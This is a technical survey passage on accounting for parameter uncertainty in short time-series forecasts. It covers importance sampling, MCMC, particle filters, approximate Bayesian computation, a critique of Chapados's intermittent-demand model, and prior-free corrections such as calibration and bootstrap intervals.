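The usual summary of the weights is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i\tilde w_i^2$, which equals the number of draws when all weights are equal. If a single draw has half of the total weight, the effective sample size is below four, however many draws there are.

This measure can look healthy simply because no draw has yet landed in the region that $g$ neglects. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, therefore examine how the largest weights are distributed. With 4,000 draws, they fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the top 190 or so. They then replace those weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve, which makes the estimates more stable. The curve's estimated shape parameter, $\hat k$, measures how heavy the tail is:

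| Value of k̂ | Behaviour of the weighted estimates |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Very stable, with or without smoothing |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | The variance of the weights is finite, but plain estimates become noisier |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but smoothed estimates are still usable |
| 0.7 to 1 | Convergence is too slow to be practical |
| 1 or more | Even the average weight does not exist, and the bias can be large |

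In one example, both the proposal and the target were ordinary exponential distributions, yet the plain estimate still jumped after 100,000 draws. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (2026) still applies the threshold of 0.7 when there are more than 2,000 draws.

The method suits short series whose models have a few parameters and a computable likelihood. After a Laplace approximation, it requires only a few thousand more evaluations of the likelihood, and it shows whether the approximation was good enough. It becomes impractical when the proposal has to cover many unknowns. According to Fearnhead and Sherlock (2025), in *MCMC for State Space Models*, the number of draws needed typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which usually limits the method to about ten dimensions. It is therefore impractical for fifty weekly states unless the proposal is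 very close to their posterior.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

MCMC does not need a good approximation to the whole posterior. It moves through the parameter space in steps, so that the time it spends in each region is proportional to the region's posterior probability. The basic version is the Metropolis algorithm. From the current value $\theta$, one step works as follows:

1. Propose a new value $\theta'$ by adding a random amount to $\theta$, with moves in opposite directions equally likely.
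2. Compute the ratio of the posterior densities, in which the unknown constant cancels:

$$
r=\frac{p(y\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')}{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)} .
$$

3. If $r$ is at least 1, move to $\theta'$. Otherwise move there with probability $r$.
4. Record the current value. If the chain did not move, this means recording $\theta$ again.

In the variance example, suppose the chain works with $\log\sigma^2$, is at $\sigma^2=s^2$ and proposes $1.49\,s^2$. The ratio of posterior densities, $r$, is then the probability that the chain moves there, 0.36. The Hastings extension multiplies $r$ by a factor that corrects for proposals that favour some directions.

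The algorithm works because, once the chain follows the posterior, being at $\theta$ and moving to $\theta'$ is as likely as being at $\theta'$ and moving to $\theta$. Both probabilities are proportional to the smaller of the two posterior densities, so later draws keep following the posterior. The algorithm also handles restricted parameters, because a proposal outside the permitted range has a posterior density of zero and the chain stays where it is.

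Successive draws are correlated, so they contain less information than independent ones. If the correlation is $\rho$ between neighbouring draws and decays geometrically with the distance between them, $S$ draws contain about as much information as $S(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent ones. The correlation is high when the steps are too small, because the chain moves slowly, and when they are too large, because the chain rejects almost every proposal.

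Hidden states often cause this problem. An analyst can alternate between drawing the states given the parameters and the parameters given the states, but then each may hold the other in place. Fearnhead and Sherlock illustrate this with a model of financial returns in which the hidden state is the logarithm of the variance and follows an AR(1) with coefficient $\phi$. The typical size of the returns can be a separate multiplier or the level around which the state moves. The two versions describe the same process, but for a series of 200 observations the correlation between successive draws of this parameter was very different:

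| φ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate multiplier | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Level of the state | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

With $\phi=0.99$, 10,000 draws would be worth about 100 independent ones in the first version and 5,500 in the second.

The number of states the chain updates at once also matters. Updating them one at a time is slow in persistent models, because each state has to stay close to its two neighbours. Fearnhead and Sherlock recommend updating blocks of states, using a normal approximation as the proposal. With $\phi=0.8$, even their worst runs accepted more than 1% of proposals for blocks of 400 states, a rate they consider reasonable. In such a model, the chain could therefore update all the states in a series of under 100 observations as a single block.

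In linear models with normal noise, the analyst can sample the parameters without sampling the states, because the Kalman filter computes the likelihood of the parameters. For counts, the R package *bssm* (Helske and Vihola, 2021) runs MCMC on the parameters with a Laplace-type approximation for the states. An optional importance-sampling step at the end removes the error from that approximation.

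Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the slope of the log posterior to propose longer moves. It treats the parameters as a ball's position on a surface that is low where the posterior density is high. At each step, the algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while, and accepts or rejects the end point using a rule like the Metropolis rule. The ball can travel far without leaving the region of high probability, so successive draws are much less correlated. The method needs derivatives, which packages such as Stan compute automatically, and it cannot handle discrete unknowns directly.

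When the drift variance in a local level model may be close to zero, the posterior surface contains a narrow funnel, because a very small drift variance forces all the levels to be almost equal. The simulated path can become unstable there, and the software then reports a "divergent transition". More than a few of these reports suggest that the draws are missing small values of the drift variance. The usual remedy is to write each change in the level as the drift's standard deviation times a standard normal variable, and to sample those variables instead of the levels.

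Analysts usually run several chains from widely separated starting points. The statistic $\hat R$ compares the spread across chains with the spread within them, and values above about 1.01 suggest that the chains have not reached the same distribution. Chains can agree even if they have all missed the same separate peak. Analysts can reduce this risk by starting some chains near each peak found by a maximum-likelihood search.

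With fewer than 100 observations, MCMC is usually fast enough to be practical for a single series. Frazier and colleagues needed about 70 seconds for 11,000 observations, so 50 would take less than a second if run time were proportional to length. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, warns of prohibitive amounts of computation in spatial and temporal problems with millions of parameters, but a model of a single short series has far fewer.

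The number of series matters more. A retailer that spent five seconds on each of 100,000 products would need almost six days on one processor, while a method 100 times faster would take about an hour and a half. The retailer could also use many processors or a network trained in advance. An analyst with one annual growth series has little reason to accept the errors of a faster approximation.

### Particle MCMC

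The Metropolis step requires the likelihood, which has no formula when the states are not linear and normal. Particle MCMC replaces it with a simulated estimate from a particle filter. The standard version of the filter represents the hidden state by many simulated values, the particles, and repeats three operations for each observation:

1. Move every particle forward at random, following the model for the state.
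2. Weight each particle by the probability of the new observation given that particle's state.
3. Draw a new set of particles with replacement, in proportion to those weights.

The third operation discards particles that no longer fit the data and copies those that do. Without it, the filter would be ordinary importance sampling over the whole path, and a few paths would soon have nearly all the weight. The average weight at each date estimates the probability of that date's observation given the earlier ones, and the product of these averages estimates the likelihood.

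The analyst then runs the Metropolis algorithm with this estimate in place of the likelihood. Although each ratio contains random error, the draws still converge to the exact posterior. This requires the estimate to be correct on average, which it is for any number of particles. The chain must also keep the estimate for its current position instead of recalculating it at every step.

The drawback is that the chain can get stuck. If it accepts a value whose likelihood estimate is far too high by chance, it may reject almost every later proposal because their estimates are much lower. A plot of the draws then shows long flat stretches. Fearnhead and Sherlock advise choosing the number of particles so that the logarithm of the estimated likelihood has a variance of about 1 at a typical parameter value.

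Shorter series need fewer particles. In Fearnhead and Sherlock's returns example, the variance with 50 particles was 4.4 for 400 observations and 2.0 for 200. With 100 particles, it was 1.8 and 0.8. Since the variance is roughly proportional to the length of the series divided by the number of particles, about 25 particles might be enough for fifty observations. Using 100 would be safer, and a chain of 10,000 steps would still involve only 50 million particle updates, which compiled code can do in seconds.

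An unusual observation can still make the likelihood estimate erratic. If sales suddenly jump far beyond what any particle predicted, one or two particles get nearly all the weight. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) studies smoothed weights in sequential Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes the particle filter. The shape parameter $\hat k$ could then help identify the dates at which a filter fails.

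### Approximate Bayesian computation

Some models can generate artificial data but give no usable probability for the observed data. A simulation of a shop, for instance, might include customers who switch products or leave when an item is out of stock. Approximate Bayesian computation requires only that the analyst can run such a model. The analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates a series of the same length as the real one, and keeps the draw if the two series are similar enough.

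A simulated series almost never matches the observed one exactly, so analysts compare a few summaries instead, such as the average, the share of weeks without sales and the correlation between neighbouring weeks. The accepted draws approximate the posterior given those summaries, which may contain less information than the full series. Because the match is only approximate, the draws also include some parameter values that fit less well. This usually makes the posterior too wide, whereas an independent variational approximation usually makes it too narrow.

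Short series are quick to simulate, but the method is limited because matches become rarer with each added summary. If one draw in ten matches on each summary and the matches are independent, one in 1,000 matches on three summaries and one in a million on six. Frazier and colleagues also note that the method does not scale well to models with many parameters. The analyst should tighten the tolerance for a match and see whether the forecast limits move. If they keep moving until almost no draws remain, the result depends on the tolerance as well as on the data.

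### From parameter draws to a forecast

All these methods can produce a set of parameter draws, and the forecast follows in nearly the same way as for an autoregression. In a state space model, each draw $i$ needs a value for the last hidden state, $x_{n,i}$, as well as the parameters $\theta_i$. Both must come from the same draw, because they are usually correlated. The forecast distribution is the weighted average

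$$
\hat P(y_{n+h}\le b)=\sum_i \tilde w_i\,P\big(y_{n+h}\le b\mid\theta_i,x_{n,i}\big),
$$

with equal weights for every method except importance sampling.

If the probability on the right has no formula, the analyst can simulate the state forward to date $n+h$. For Poisson sales, the demand rate at that date gives an exact probability for every possible number of units sold, so the analyst can average these probabilities across simulations without simulating the sales.

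Krüger and colleagues find that many researchers instead fit a normal curve to the mean and standard deviation of simulated future values. When counts are low or the forecast is skewed, this shortcut introduces an error that simulating more values does not remove. For example, forecast sales of an item that usually sells nothing might have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the normal curve would then give negative sales a probability of 31%.

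The number of draws needed depends on which part of the distribution matters. With 1,000 independent draws of demand, the estimate of the stock level that demand has a 1% chance of exceeding depends on the ten highest draws. The standard error of that 1% probability is about 0.3 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes 10,000 independent draws, or a longer chain if the draws are correlated.

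## A worked case: demand for slow-moving goods

A spare part that sells in one month out of four provides little evidence about its demand, but someone still has to decide how many to stock. Chapados built a Bayesian model for such items, partly because the best existing model was fitted by maximum likelihood and ignored parameter uncertainty. His forecasts scored better, but it is much less clear that accounting for parameter uncertainty was the reason.

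He used three datasets:

| | Bug spray | Glue sticks | IT spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 24 stores | 2,033 stores | 3,055 items |
| Frequency | Weekly | Weekly | Monthly |
| Observations per series | 66 | 79 | 48 |
| Observations before the first forecast | 53 | 65 | 24 |
| Average sales in periods with any | 6.3 | 1.5 | 23.7 |
| Average periods between sales | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

### The maximum-likelihood rival

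The existing model comes from Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2012), in *Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories*. Demand in each period follows a negative binomial distribution, which describes counts whose variance exceeds their mean. (In the simpler Poisson distribution the two are equal.) The mean changes according to

$$
\mu_t = c + \phi\,\mu_{t-1} + a\,y_{t-1},
$$

so high sales raise expected demand in the next period, and the effect then fades. The working-paper version, *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items* (2010), gives the procedure. It estimates all the parameters by maximum likelihood, including the starting mean, and then simulates 100,000 futures at the estimated values. This is a plug-in forecast.

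Snyder and colleagues tested it on 1,046 monthly series of car-part sales, with 45 months for fitting and six for testing. On their likelihood measure, it was 20.5% better than a Poisson distribution with a constant mean. A negative binomial with a constant mean was already 14.5% better than the Poisson, so most of the gain came from the shape of the distribution rather than from letting the mean vary over time. They left out 1,463 other complete series with too few sales and acknowledged that applying maximum likelihood to single series would be ineffective for new items. In their follow-up, *Intermittent demand forecasting for inventory control* (2012), they took a multi-series approach and looked for methods that also work with small samples.

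### Chapados's model and its fit

Chapados lets expected demand depend on a hidden state $\eta_t$, its logarithm, which follows an AR(1):

$$
y_t \sim \text{NB}(e^{\eta_t}, \alpha), \qquad \eta_t = \mu + \phi(\eta_{t-1}-\mu) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, 1/\tau).
$$

If expected demand is $M$, the variance of sales is $M + M^2/\alpha$. Sales vary widely when the size parameter $\alpha$ is small and approach a Poisson distribution as it grows. In the rival model, the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean, and expected demand changes only in response to past sales, whereas here it has its own random shocks. Chapados adds an extra probability of zero sales, to cover cases such as a shop running out of stock, and lets seasons or promotions shift $\eta_t$.

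The parameters of each series come from distributions that all series in a group share, and these distributions have priors themselves. The prior mean of $\phi$ is always above 0.5. With every setting in the middle of its range, $\phi$ has a prior mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of only 0.014. Such a prior counteracts the downward bias of maximum likelihood in short persistent series, even before any averaging over parameters.

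The posterior has no formula, so Chapados uses a Laplace approximation. He finds its peak over all the hidden states and parameters together, whereas INLA would treat the two separately. A joint peak tends to understate how much demand drifts, because a smooth path of states makes small shocks look likely, and small shocks favour a smooth path. Chapados found that the approximation slightly underestimated the variance of future states compared with MCMC.

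He accepted this for the sake of speed. A fit took a few seconds, MCMC took about 30 times as long, and a large retail chain may need forecasts for 100 million series.

### The forecast scores

Chapados refitted every model as each new observation arrived. In the main comparison he fitted each series separately, so pooling did not contribute to these results. The table shows the logarithmic score, which is the average negative log-likelihood per period, at a horizon of eight periods. Lower is better. The first two rows use simple point forecasts as the means of Poisson distributions. Croston's method, from 1972, smooths the size of sales and the time between them separately.

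| Method | Bug spray | Glue sticks | IT spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croston, Poisson | 2.827 | 0.880 | 16.76 |
| Exponential smoothing, Poisson | 2.775 | 0.866 | 18.49 |
| Maximum-likelihood rival | 2.384 | 0.889 | 38.24 |
| Chapados, Laplace | 2.378 | 0.825 | 4.91 |
| Chapados, MCMC | 2.595 | 0.829 | – |
| Chapados, Laplace, with seasons | 2.265 | – | – |
| Chapados, MCMC, with seasons | 2.362 | – | – |

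For bug spray, the Laplace version and the rival are practically tied. The difference of 0.006 means Chapados's model gave the actual sales about 0.6% more probability on (geometric) average. This difference could easily be chance, because there were only 24 stores and only six starting dates with eight weeks of data after them. Adding seasonal terms improved the score by 0.113, almost twenty times as much.

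The glue-stick result is more convincing. The difference of 0.064 corresponds to 6.6% more probability, and it comes from 2,033 stores. But exponential smoothing with a Poisson distribution also beat the rival there, which suggests the rival suited these data poorly.

The large gap for IT spare parts must come mostly from extreme cases. The point forecasts were almost equally accurate, with relative squared errors of 155.28 for the rival and 155.23 for Chapados's model, so the difference comes from how much probability each forecast assigned to unusual sales. Suppose a part sells 0.5 units a month on average and a customer then orders 20. A Poisson forecast scores 56.7 for that month, while a negative binomial with the same mean and a size of 0.5 scores 16.3. A few such months can dominate an average. Snyder and colleagues used a trimmed mean for their scores on total demand over several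 months for this reason, but Chapados reports plain averages.

Allowing for parameter uncertainty could help a great deal in such cases. If past sales vary little, the maximum likelihood estimate may be the Poisson limit. An analyst who gave that limit 90% of the posterior weight and a size parameter of 0.5 the other 10% would score no worse than 18.6 for the same order. However, Chapados fixes the size parameter and the extra probability of zero at their estimates when he forecasts, because he considers the uncertainty about them small. That assumption is doubtful for a part with 24 months of history and a sale about every four months, because the size parameter must then be estimated from about six sales.

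### A faulty step in the predictive distribution

To forecast sales, the analyst must average the negative binomial distribution over the uncertain log-mean. Chapados replaces this average with a single negative binomial whose mean is the average of $e^{\eta}$. He justifies this step by a rule that the sum of independent negative binomial variables with the same size $\alpha$ is also negative binomial with size $\alpha$.

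The rule is wrong as stated. The sum of two independent negative binomial variables, each with mean 1 and size 2, has a variance of 3, but a negative binomial with mean 2 and size 2 has a variance of 4. A correct rule for sums would not help either, because next week's sales come from one unknown log-mean, not from the sum of many.

The law of total variance shows what the shortcut leaves out. Let $M=e^\eta$ have mean $m=2$, let the log-mean have a standard deviation of $s=0.5$, and let $\alpha=2$. For a normal $\eta$, the average of $M^2$ is $m^2e^{s^2}$, or 5.14. Then

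$$
\operatorname{Var}(y)=\underbrace{m+\frac{m^2e^{s^2}}{\alpha}}_{\text{average variance}}+\underbrace{m^2\big(e^{s^2}-1\big)}_{\text{variance of the mean}}
= (2+2.57)+1.14 \approx 5.7 .
$$

The shortcut gives $m+m^2/\alpha=4$. Under it, uncertainty about the log-mean raises the centre of the forecast, since $m$ is 13% higher than $e^{E[\eta]}$, but does not widen the forecast accordingly.

| | Shortcut | Full average |
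|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Probability of no sales | 25% | 29% |
| Probability of selling more than 9 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Stock that demand exceeds at most 1% of the time | 9 | 11 |

A shop that stocked nine units on the strength of the shortcut would run out almost three times as often as it expected.

The analyst can correct the forecast by averaging the probabilities of each number of sales over draws of $\eta$, as with Poisson sales. Here the draws come from a normal distribution with mean 0.568 and standard deviation 0.5. The analyst can also draw $\alpha$ and the extra probability of zero, which removes the other simplification. If only $\eta$ varies, a weighted average over about twenty evenly spaced values gives the same answer without random draws, so the correction is practical even for a retailer with millions of series.

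### Why MCMC scored worse

MCMC approximates the posterior more accurately than Laplace, but without seasonal terms it scored worse on bug spray eight weeks ahead, at 2.595 compared with 2.378 for Laplace. The gap one week ahead was 0.035. If the model and prior are right, the exact posterior predictive distribution has the best expected score, so either something in the setup was wrong or the result was due to chance.

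The missing seasonal terms are the most likely cause. Bug spray sales are strongly seasonal, and a model without seasonal terms can fit their rise and fall only with large, persistent shocks. Under an accurate posterior, similar shocks continue into the future, so long-range forecasts are wide. The Laplace fit favours smaller shocks, and the shortcut then leaves out part of the remaining spread. Both errors narrow the forecast, which may have happened to help with this wrong model. The results with seasonal terms are consistent with this explanation. The gap shrank to 0.097, and MCMC's relative squared error became slightly lower than Laplace's (0.693 versus 0.714).

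Without seasons, MCMC's point forecasts were also worse, with a relative squared error of 1.026 compared with 0.837. Expected demand is the average of $e^\eta$, so a few draws with a large shock variance can pull it far upwards. With a gamma prior on $\tau$, the exact average is infinite but the median and other quantiles are finite, so the median is the better forecast to report from this model.

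A mix-up in specifying the gamma priors could have a similar effect. The paper defines them by a scale parameter, while Stan, the program that ran the MCMC, uses a rate, the inverse of the scale. Confusing the two would change the typical size of a shock to the log-mean from about 0.1 to 1.3. The paper's plots for one series show similar posteriors from both methods, which makes such a large error less likely. Chance may also account for part of the gap, since the comparison covers only 24 stores and six overlapping forecast periods.

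### How much of the gain comes from parameter uncertainty?

Chapados's comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the treatment of parameter uncertainty, because his model also differs from the rival in its count distribution, hidden state and priors. If he computed his published scores with the shortcut, as the paper describes, parameter uncertainty affected his Laplace forecasts only by raising their means. Most of the gain would then have to come from the model and the priors.

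A fair test would keep Chapados's model and change only the estimation. The analyst would forecast once from the maximum-likelihood estimates, once from the posterior peak, and once by averaging over the full posterior. The difference between the first two forecasts would show the effect of the priors, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of averaging.

A rough calculation suggests where averaging over the parameters matters. If demand has a constant mean of 2 and a size parameter $\alpha$ of 2, average demand over 48 months has a variance of 4/48, or 0.08. Uncertainty about the mean then adds only 2% to the forecast variance. If demand drifts, so that the log-mean has a standard deviation of 0.5 at the forecast date, the forecast variance rises by 43%. The parameters to worry about are therefore the drift's magnitude and persistence, along with $\alpha$ if high stock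 levels matter.

Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, come closer to a fair test. Their model has one part for whether an item sells in a given period and another for how much it sells, and related items share priors. They compared plugging in estimates of these priors with averaging over the full posterior by MCMC. The average loss, which measures the accuracy of five forecast quantiles from the 10% to the 90% point, differed by less than 0.1%.

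That result has limited scope because the plug-in version already allows for uncertainty about each item's chance of a sale and average sale size. It leaves out uncertainty about how much sale sizes vary and about the shared priors, which thousands of series determine well. The loss also excludes the 99% point, where errors in a variance harm the forecast most.

### Very short histories

Chapados also tested pooling on the bug spray data. He kept only the last four weeks before the forecast period for 20 of the 24 stores, and the full histories for the other four. Fitting all the stores together instead of separately reduced the relative squared error of the 20 stores from 7.69 to 4.13 and the relative absolute error from 2.13 to 1.75. Four weeks of data are too few to show a seasonal pattern, so the pooled model estimated it from the four stores with full histories.

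The negative log-likelihood fell only from 79.04 to 72.77. If Chapados calculated it per period, as in the main comparison, even the pooled forecasts gave some outcomes almost no probability. The test shows that pooling can supply a missing seasonal pattern when stores sell the same seasonal product, but it does not show that the resulting intervals are reliable.

Bai and Chu measured the value of shared priors more broadly by switching them off within the same model. The table shows how much this raised the average loss on three sets of monthly spare-part series. A negative figure means the model did better without shared priors.

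| Months of history | Auto parts (3,000 series) | Car parts (2,509 series) | Royal Air Force parts (5,000 series) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.2% | 2.3% | 11.8% |
| 12 | 2.0% | −1.1% | −2.8% |
| 24 | – | −1.8% | 0.5% |
| 48 | – | – | 1.4% |
| All (18, 45 and 72) | 1.2% | −2.2% | 0.7% |

Shared priors clearly helped with six months of data but made forecasts worse with 45 months of car-part sales, perhaps because the model pulled dissimilar parts towards a common pattern. Bai and Chu call the Air Force result at 12 months unstable, because they had to regroup the parts from only 12 observations.

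With six months of data, their model also beat a more flexible one that fits each series separately, from *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025). The advantage was 6.6% for auto parts and 11.3% for Air Force parts, and it shrank to 1.6% and 3.0% with all the data.

### Later models and the upper tail

Since Chapados, researchers have continued to look for models that can handle many series. In *Bayesian Forecasting of Many Count-Valued Time Series*, Berry and West (2020) forecast supermarket sales of related items several steps ahead. Comparing such models is difficult because common accuracy measures can reward a useless forecast. For the Air Force parts in Bai and Chu's study, a forecast of zero sales in every month had an average loss of 0.267, slightly better than their own model's 0.268. Treated as an 80% interval, this forecast contained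 92% of outcomes but missed every month in which anyone needed a part. Snyder and colleagues had already found that a forecast of zero gave the smallest absolute error one month ahead.

Stock decisions depend on the upper tail of the forecast distribution. Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) examined this tail for eleven methods in *fable.intermittent*. They fitted the methods to 12 and 18 months of auto-part sales, and to 60 and 72 months of Air Force demand. The table shows each method's average loss for the 99.5% point of the distribution (lower is better).

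| Method | Auto parts | Air Force parts |
|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial with a moving mean (Snyder, Ord and Beaumont) | 0.045 | 0.215 |
| Best-fitting constant distribution | 0.052 | 0.221 |
| Distribution of past sales | 0.100 | 0.234 |
| Bayesian, negative binomial | 0.041 | 0.225 |
| Bayesian, Poisson | 0.055 | 0.375 |

The older method that Chapados used for comparison performed well. For Air Force parts, a constant distribution came close to it, and Damato and colleagues found constant distributions hard to beat at forecasting average demand and the middle of the distribution when histories were short or sparse. Reusing past sales as the forecast worked badly for auto parts, because the forecast could never exceed the highest of the 18 monthly values.

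Both Bayesian methods update a prior as sales arrive, but the Poisson version did much worse, especially for Air Force parts. Damato and colleagues explain that its distribution for the Poisson mean often has too little variance, so its forecasts are almost the same as plain Poisson forecasts. Averaging over the mean did not compensate for the count distribution being too narrow.

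## Corrections that need no prior

A statistical office whose readers hold many different views may not want its forecast intervals to depend on a prior, and it can widen them without one. Most methods keep the model and calculate, by formula or simulation, how much the parameter estimates would vary from sample to sample. Conformal prediction instead measures forecast errors on data held back from fitting.

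### Adding a term for estimation error

The simplest correction adds a term for estimation error to the plug-in variance, as the derivative formula does for an AR(1). Ansley and Kohn extended the idea to state space models in 1986. Let $\hat a$ be the estimated level of demand for a spare part, $\hat P$ the variance that the Kalman filter reports for it, and $V$ the large-sample covariance matrix of the estimated parameters. The corrected variance is

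$$
\hat P + d'Vd, \qquad d=\frac{\partial \hat a}{\partial\theta}.
$$

The extra term is large when a small change in the parameters would change the estimated level a lot. It takes almost no computation, and it shows how much of the uncertainty comes from estimation.

Hamilton proposed a simulated version in the same year. The analyst draws parameter values from a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate, runs the filter with each draw, averages the resulting variances and adds the variance of the estimated levels across draws. This is the law of total variance again, with a normal distribution in place of the posterior. *Bayesian Prediction Mean Squared Error for State Space Models with Estimated Parameters* (Quenneville and Singh, 2000) therefore treats both corrections as approximations to a Bayesian variance. An analyst who uses them doesn't have to state a prior, but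 gets roughly the result a flat prior would give.

Rodríguez and Ruiz, in *Bootstrap prediction mean squared errors of unobserved states*, tested Hamilton's version on a local level model whose drift had half the standard deviation of the noise. With 40 observations, the plug-in variance of the level was 13.6% too low on average. Hamilton's correction reduced the shortfall to 6.9%. A bootstrap reduced it to 1.9% by replacing the normal distribution with estimates from simulated series. With 100 observations, the shortfalls were 6.5%, 3.1% and 1.3%, respectively.

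The effect on a forecast of next week's sales is smaller, because most of that forecast's variance comes from the noise. A 13.6% shortfall for the level would make the sales interval only about 3% too narrow if the noise variance is right. The test also avoids the hardest cases, because its $\lambda$ is 20, and at that value the drift estimate is zero in only 2% to 7% of series. Pfeffermann and Tiller, in *Bootstrap Approximation to Prediction MSE for State-Space Models with Estimated Parameters*, warn that the earlier corrections may not work at all when parameters are close to a boundary.

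### Predictive likelihood and confidence distributions

Predictive likelihood, which Lauritzen and Hinkley developed in the 1970s, removes the unknown parameters algebraically. Let $s$ be a sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that contains everything they reveal about $\theta$. The predictive likelihood of a future value $z$ is

$$
\frac{f(z;\theta)\,f(s_{y};\theta)}{f(s_{y,z};\theta)},
$$

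where $s_y$ summarizes the past data and $s_{y,z}$ summarizes the past data together with $z$. The parameter cancels. For independent normal observations with known variance $\sigma^2$, the statistic is the sample mean, and the ratio is proportional to

$$
\exp\!\left(-\frac{(z-\bar y)^2}{2\sigma^2(1+1/n)}\right).
$$

For independent normal data with an unknown mean and known variance $\sigma^2$, predictive likelihood gives a normal distribution with the correct forecast variance, $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$, without a prior. However, Hinkley showed that predictive likelihood equals a Bayesian predictive distribution with a uniform prior on the sufficient statistic of the combined data.

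Many time series models have no convenient sufficient statistic, so Cooley and Parke use the maximum-likelihood estimates instead, which are sufficient in large samples. They compared this method with three others in their AR(1) simulation, with $\phi$ = 0.9, 100 observations and forecasts starting from 5. The table shows how often a nominal 80% interval would contain the future value, calculated from their results for the 10th and 90th percentiles. "Redrawn coefficients" means drawing new coefficients for each simulated future from a normal distribution around the estimates, which Cooley and Parke consider numerically very close to a flat-prior Bayesian analysis.

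| Steps ahead | Plug-in | Added variance | Redrawn coefficients | Predictive likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| 5 | 71% | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| 10 | 70% | 75% | 77% | 77% |
| 20 | 71% | 75% | 76% | 76% |

The three corrections differ little. None reaches 80%, because the estimates of $\phi$ are too low on average. The added variance widens the interval but leaves its centre at the plug-in value. At ten steps, the true centre is 1.74. Redrawing the coefficients raised the average centre from 1.36 to 1.55, and predictive likelihood raised it to 1.62, because increasing $\phi$ by a given amount raises $\phi^{10}$ more than decreasing $\phi$ by the same amount lowers it.

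A confidence distribution offers another way to average over parameter values without a prior. Its percentiles are confidence limits for the parameter, so its 5% and 95% points enclose a 90% confidence interval. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (Tian, Meng and colleagues, 2020) cites a general framework by Shen and co-authors that uses this distribution in place of the posterior in the predictive integral. For a normal mean with known variance, the confidence distribution is the same as the flat-prior posterior, so both give the same forecast.

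### Calibrating the nominal level

Calibration leaves the plug-in formula alone and changes the level the analyst asks for. Cox proposed it in 1975 using large-sample expansions, and Beran replaced the algebra with simulation in 1990:

1. Fit the model and treat the estimates as the true parameters.
2. Simulate many series of the same length, each with its future values.
3. Refit the model to each series, compute plug-in limits at several nominal levels, and record how often each level's limits hold.
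4. Find the nominal level whose actual coverage is the one wanted, and use it with the original estimates.

With thirty independent normal observations, a nominal 95% plug-in interval contains the next value 93.2% of the time, and getting 95% coverage requires a nominal level of 96.5%. In a regression with six coefficients and the same number of observations, the required nominal level at a point of average leverage is 98.9%. Both adjustments are exact because coverage does not depend on the true parameters.

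In an autoregression it does depend on them, so calibration is only approximate. Under standard conditions, calibration reduces the coverage error from order $1/n$ to a smaller order. In 2004, Vidoni derived formulas that do the same for time series models without simulation. Fonseca and colleagues find the simulated version much simpler to compute and equivalent to this order. They tested it on AR(1) series of 20 observations, with the mean known and the last value fixed at 1. The upper limits were meant to hold jointly for the next one, two or five values, with a nominal probability of 90%.

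| Values ahead | φ | Plug-in | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 87.1% | 89.9% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 80.9% | 86.1% |

Calibration removed most of the shortfall at $\phi=0.5$. At 0.8 the results were less regular. There was no improvement for a single value, which is odd because the corresponding 95% limit improved from 92.4% to 94.8%. Each figure has a standard error of up to one percentage point. Part of the remaining shortfall is expected, because the series are simulated from the estimated $\phi$, which is usually too low, and plug-in limits do better in less persistent series.

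The strongest argument for calibration is that it targets coverage directly and works with any interval. An analyst could even apply it to a Bayesian interval, but would have to repeat the Bayesian calculation for every simulated series.

### The bootstrap

The methods so far usually assume normal shocks. A bootstrap can take the shape of the shocks from the data. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (1999), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, give the following procedure for an AR(p):

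1. Fit the model by least squares. Centre the residuals on zero and multiply them by $\sqrt{(n-p)/(n-2p)}$, because the fitting makes them too small.
2. Build an artificial series of the same length by running the fitted equation forward with shocks drawn at random, with replacement, from the residuals.
3. Re-estimate the coefficients from the artificial series.
4. Forecast with the new coefficients from the last $p$ values of the real series, adding further resampled shocks.
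5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about a thousand times and take the percentiles of the simulated future values.

Earlier bootstraps made every artificial series end with the last observed values, so they had to generate each series backwards in time. Pascual and colleagues use those values only in step 4, which makes the method easier to program and extends it to models with moving-average terms.

Skipping steps 2 and 3 gives a bootstrap that holds the parameters fixed. It allows for skewed shocks but not for estimation error, so comparing it with the full bootstrap isolates the effect of estimation. In *Effects of parameter estimation on prediction densities*, Pascual, Romo and Ruiz made this comparison on 1,000 series with normal shocks, in which each value depends on the previous value (coefficient 0.7) and the previous shock (−0.3). The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

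| Observations | Steps ahead | Normal plug-in | Bootstrap, parameters fixed | Bootstrap, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 25 | 3 | 93.6% | 90.8% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 1 | 94.0% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| 50 | 3 | 94.4% | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

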